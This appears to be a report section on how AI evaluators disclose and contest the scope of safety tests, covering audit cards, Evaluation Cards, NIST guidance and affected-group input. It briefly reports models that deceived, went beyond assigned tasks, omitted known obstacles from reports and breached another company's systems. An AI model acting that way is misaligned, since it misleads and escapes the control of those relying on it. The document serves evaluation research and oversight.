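A limited test can be a good reason not to release a model even if it is a poor basis for calling the model safe. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

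According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the cancelled model was likely to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability would also have made its faults more serious, because a person who leaves a model to work alone depends on it to stay within the task and report honestly.

OpenAI didn't need to know how the model behaved in every language or with every kind of user to make this decision. If a model fails 20 percent of the time in tests that cover 90 percent of its use, its overall failure rate is at least 18 percent, even if it never fails in the other 10 percent. A good published score is weaker evidence, because failures in the untested uses can easily make the overall rate worse than the score suggests.

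The decision still required a judgment about how much deception was too much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions can also mislead the person relying on the model. The two cases may differ greatly in degree, and OpenAI may have been right both times.

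## Ways to disclose and contest a scope

A scoping choice can be a problem because readers don't know that anyone made it, or because it was a bad choice. Better reporting can fix the first problem, but fixing the second usually requires giving someone besides the original evaluator a say in what to test.

### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for evaluators to fill in when they publish results, either as a separate document or inside a system card. Evaluators would state which aspects of the system they "explicitly excluded". They would also state who chose them, who paid them, what access they had and what changes would make their findings out of date.

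The researchers compared 20 reports on leading models, published by developers and outside bodies between October 2023 and February 2025, with this checklist. For each subject on it, a report scored 0 if it didn't cover the subject, 1 if it covered it a little and 2 if it covered it comprehensively.

| Subject | What the card asks for | Mean score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What could make the findings unreliable | 1.30 |
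| Scope | The version, parts and risks tested | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to correct it | 1.10 |
| Evaluators | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | What the evaluators took for granted | 0.56 |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, and their time and computing power | 0.35 |
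| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job, their pay and their conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

All 20 reports described their scope at least briefly, and five did so thoroughly. Only three addressed integrity, and they mostly covered the terms for people hired as a human comparison, not for the evaluators. Five reports gave the public a way to submit corrections. No report explained what would make its findings obsolete.

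Official rules did little to fill these gaps. Of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about integrity and two for disclosure about access. Some evaluators have since become more open. For example, METR's 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 began with the date and the access METR had.

### Showing the gaps

Audit cards depend on evaluators agreeing to fill them in. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that instead collects published results from existing databases and leaderboards and shows missing information as blanks. The website's principles, set out in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, include "Gaps are data" and a rule against estimating missing scores.

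The site also traces each score to the test behind it. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. When settings are missing, the site shows readers without technical training a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

When the researchers wrote their paper, the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the documentation the researchers looked for, equivalent to three of 28 items. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider had published results, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders'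 included 16.6 percent of them on average.

An empty field may mean that nobody ran the test, that somebody ran it and didn't publish the result, or that the automatic collection missed it. The site also can't show every gap in a scope, because it has no field for a harm that nobody has built a benchmark for, and its collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks. An audit card's open question about exclusions can reveal these omissions, but only if the evaluator thinks of them and is willing to mention them.

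### A sample scope statement

A useful statement can be short. Suppose the company whose chatbot gave 12 abusive replies to 1,000 insulting messages publishes this:

**Claim.** Our chatbot gives an abusive reply about 1.2 percent of the time when customers insult it in English (95 percent confidence interval: 0.7 to 2.1 percent). Our staff chose the scope, ran the test and graded the replies. Nobody outside the company reviewed their work.

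| Part of the scope | Covered | Left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Abusive language | Leaks of personal data; wrong advice about refunds | Our security team tests for leaks separately. We put abuse ahead of refund errors because we can correct a refund later. |
| Languages | English | Spanish, which 18 percent of our customers use | We have no Spanish-speaking grader and did not want to delay the launch. |
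| People | Customers writing as adults | Teenagers | We had no sample of teenagers' messages. |
| Conditions of use | Single messages to the model without our filter | The filter; long conversations | We change the filter weekly. Long conversations take longer to grade. |

**Contamination.** Not controlled. The messages came from a public collection that the model may have seen in training.

**When we will test again.** If we change the model, add a language or receive five complaints about abusive replies in one month.

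The entry on contamination follows advice in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which treats "not controlled" as a legitimate answer because it helps people interpret the score. An evaluator who had to write either "controlled" or nothing would be tempted to write "controlled".

The reasons are as important to disclose as the exclusions because they give critics something to check. For example, a critic can check whether the lack of a Spanish-speaking grader was a practical limit. If each reply takes a minute to grade, a temporary grader could get through 1,000 in about 17 hours. The Spanish test was therefore feasible, and the company chose to launch earlier rather than find out how the chatbot treats nearly a fifth of its customers. It may have had a good commercial reason, but a Spanish-speaking customer can now dispute that choice.

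### Official guidance

Governments have begun to recommend this kind of disclosure. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures their target directly or only a stand-in for it. It also advises against claims that go beyond a benchmark's scope.

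The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, built on this draft in its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the guidance in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, specify what the test covers and "acknowledge any excluded aspects".

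The guidance also warns that automated grading can affect what evaluators choose to test, because they may drift toward things "that are readily machine-scoreable". For instance, a simple program can count swear words in a chatbot's replies but will miss a polite reply that humiliates the customer. If the company then defines abuse as swearing, its test will be cheap and consistent but will leave out some of the worst replies. The network therefore wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample.

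The network says its document focuses on automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. It says the document leaves out red-teaming, studies of whether AI helps people carry out tasks, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The chatbot test and many safety tests are of this last kind.

The document also leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It notes that a precise definition limits the claims an evaluator can make, but its steps give little help with wording the conclusion. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from the Canadian government department ISED, addresses this by asking evaluators to state the test's purpose, the uses it applies to, its languages, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a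 rival's score of 87 may not mean that the rival is better.

NIST has kept adding drafts, including one from July with templates for publicly documenting models and datasets. Another, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives. This makes sense for organisations with very different systems, but it leaves each one to choose its objectives. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much help AI gives people, one of the subjects the network had left out ("SI" is NIST's abbreviation for "super intelligence").

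### Letting affected groups choose harms

The chatbot company could follow all of this advice and still launch without a Spanish test, because disclosure reveals a judgment but leaves the same people in charge of it. Involving the people at risk is one way to change the judgment.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tried this in response to the draft of NIST AI 800-2. The group tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial steering, the practice of directing people toward or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. An evaluator could look for steering by sending a model two requests that differ only in a detail suggesting the buyer's race, then comparing the neighbourhoods it recommends.

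The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups argued in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the most important decisions come at the beginning, when evaluators define what to measure and why. They wrote that existing benchmarks, even well-made ones, had largely missed discriminatory steering. They wanted NIST to recommend discrimination tests for AI used in areas such as housing, lending and employment, and to require evaluators to document whether their chosen benchmark can detect discrimination.

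The exercise put a neglected harm into a test and gave the groups evidence for their proposals. It isn't clear whether it changed NIST's guidance. It also took more work than a standard benchmark would have, because the automated scoring missed invented facts and faulty prompts, so people had to read the raw data. The alliance also found that its test would stop working if the company behind its grader model withdrew that model.

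NFHA is an advocacy group, so its choice of harm isn't the same as a choice by homebuyers. In the workshops on "erasure", the researchers consulted individuals directly, but only after picking the harm themselves. The housing groups had more control over the question than the workshop participants, who had more direct influence on the test they discussed.

### Letting outsiders choose the question

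Independent researchers can also change a scope by running the test that a developer left out. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in Gender Shades, their audit of face-labelling programs. Microsoft and IBM promised improvements, and a follow-up audit published in 2019 found that the gaps in accuracy between groups had shrunk, although IBM's program still misclassified about 17 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, but they could test only publicly available systems.

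Outsiders can't test an unreleased model this way unless its developer agrees, as Anthropic did when it gave METR employee-like access.

In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can't see whether another party's results would disagree. Where separate organisations had published results on the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold set by Ghosh and colleagues. They apply the same threshold to large and small tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

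### Letting incidents reopen a scope

An evaluator can also revise a scope after something goes wrong. After one of its models breached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI responded by building its planted-target test, which directly measures a danger that earlier tests hadn't prevented. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the breach also strengthened calls for more realistic test environments.

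The drawback of learning this way is that somebody has to be harmed first, in this case another company. Developers may also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of the last incident. OpenAI's new test, for instance, had only two planted targets.

Evaluators also need to hear about incidents. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), they discussed gaps in preparedness, and the resulting report lists information sharing as an area for future work.

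An evaluator can decide in advance what would reopen the scope, as the chatbot company did with its limit of five complaints. Suppose the chatbot receives 500 insulting messages a month. At a failure rate of 1.2 percent, it should give six abusive replies. If a third of the customers who receive one complain, the company should expect two complaints a month. It would get five or more by chance in only about 5 percent of months, so five complaints would be a good reason to suspect the test had missed something, perhaps in Spanish or in long conversations. The limit wouldn't help with leaked data, because customers may never find out about a leak.

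### Good paperwork, weak tests

A company can report a poor test thoroughly. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly evaluators reported their work, so a report could get full marks on outside review by justifying why it had none. They also acknowledge that readers may struggle to verify what evaluators disclose. A complete form could therefore be used for audit-washing. Filling it in also takes time that a small organisation might otherwise spend on testing.

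This objection is strong against treating a completed form as a safety certificate but weaker against disclosure itself. If a company admits that nobody reviewed its work, a customer can at least give the results less weight. Evaluation Cards reduce the burden by collecting information that already exists, and they don't award grades that a company could advertise.

Customers and officials also have to notice the disclosed exclusions. Interviewees told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports at a high level. The most important exclusions should therefore appear beside the main claim rather than in an appendix.

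### What evaluators can't safely publish

Publishing some details of a test would help an attacker or spoil the test. ISED suggests withholding dangerous datasets, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough test questions to stop developers from training on them. Evaluators can instead describe how they made and checked a dataset. If they must keep their method of generating questions secret, *Benchmark Contamination* recommends naming a date after which readers should stop comparing scores.

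Disclosing an exclusion can occasionally be dangerous. If a developer announced that it hadn't tested its safeguards against weapons questions in Hausa, attackers would know where to try first. ISED recommends giving different details to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the system's developer. Under this approach, the developer could tell a government institute exactly which languages were untested and tell the public only that some were. The public wouldn't have the full details, but somebody outside the company could still object.

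The same reasoning can't justify hiding everything. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the US government announced in August that it had finished its framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. The reasoning doesn't cover the start date, because knowing it wouldn't help someone build a weapon.

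### Who takes part

People who comment on technical drafts are rarely typical of the people AI could harm. The groups that signed the housing letter had staff who could read NIST's draft and respond within 60 days. Mistreated customers with no organisation to represent them probably didn't take part. Groups also tend to ask for tests of the harms they work on, so somebody still has to choose between a discrimination test and a biosecurity test when there isn't enough money for both.

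But a company's own staff are unrepresentative too, and they have an interest in the result. Adding a few outside groups can improve a scope without making the process fully democratic. It helps to publish who took part and what they asked for, so that anyone can check which groups are missing and which requests were rejected. NIST didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but it puts submissions about its documentation templates on the public record.

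### How many exclusions to list

A complete list of what a test left out would be too long to be useful. Three questions from Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* can help shorten it: what somebody is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. An evaluator can start with omissions that the claim appears to cover, giving priority to those that put particular people at risk.

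The broader the claim, the longer the list of exclusions has to be. If the company advertises its chatbot as "safe", it has to mention leaks, refunds, Spanish, teenagers, long conversations and much else. Most of those exclusions are already clear if it claims only that the chatbot is rarely abusive when someone insults it once in English.
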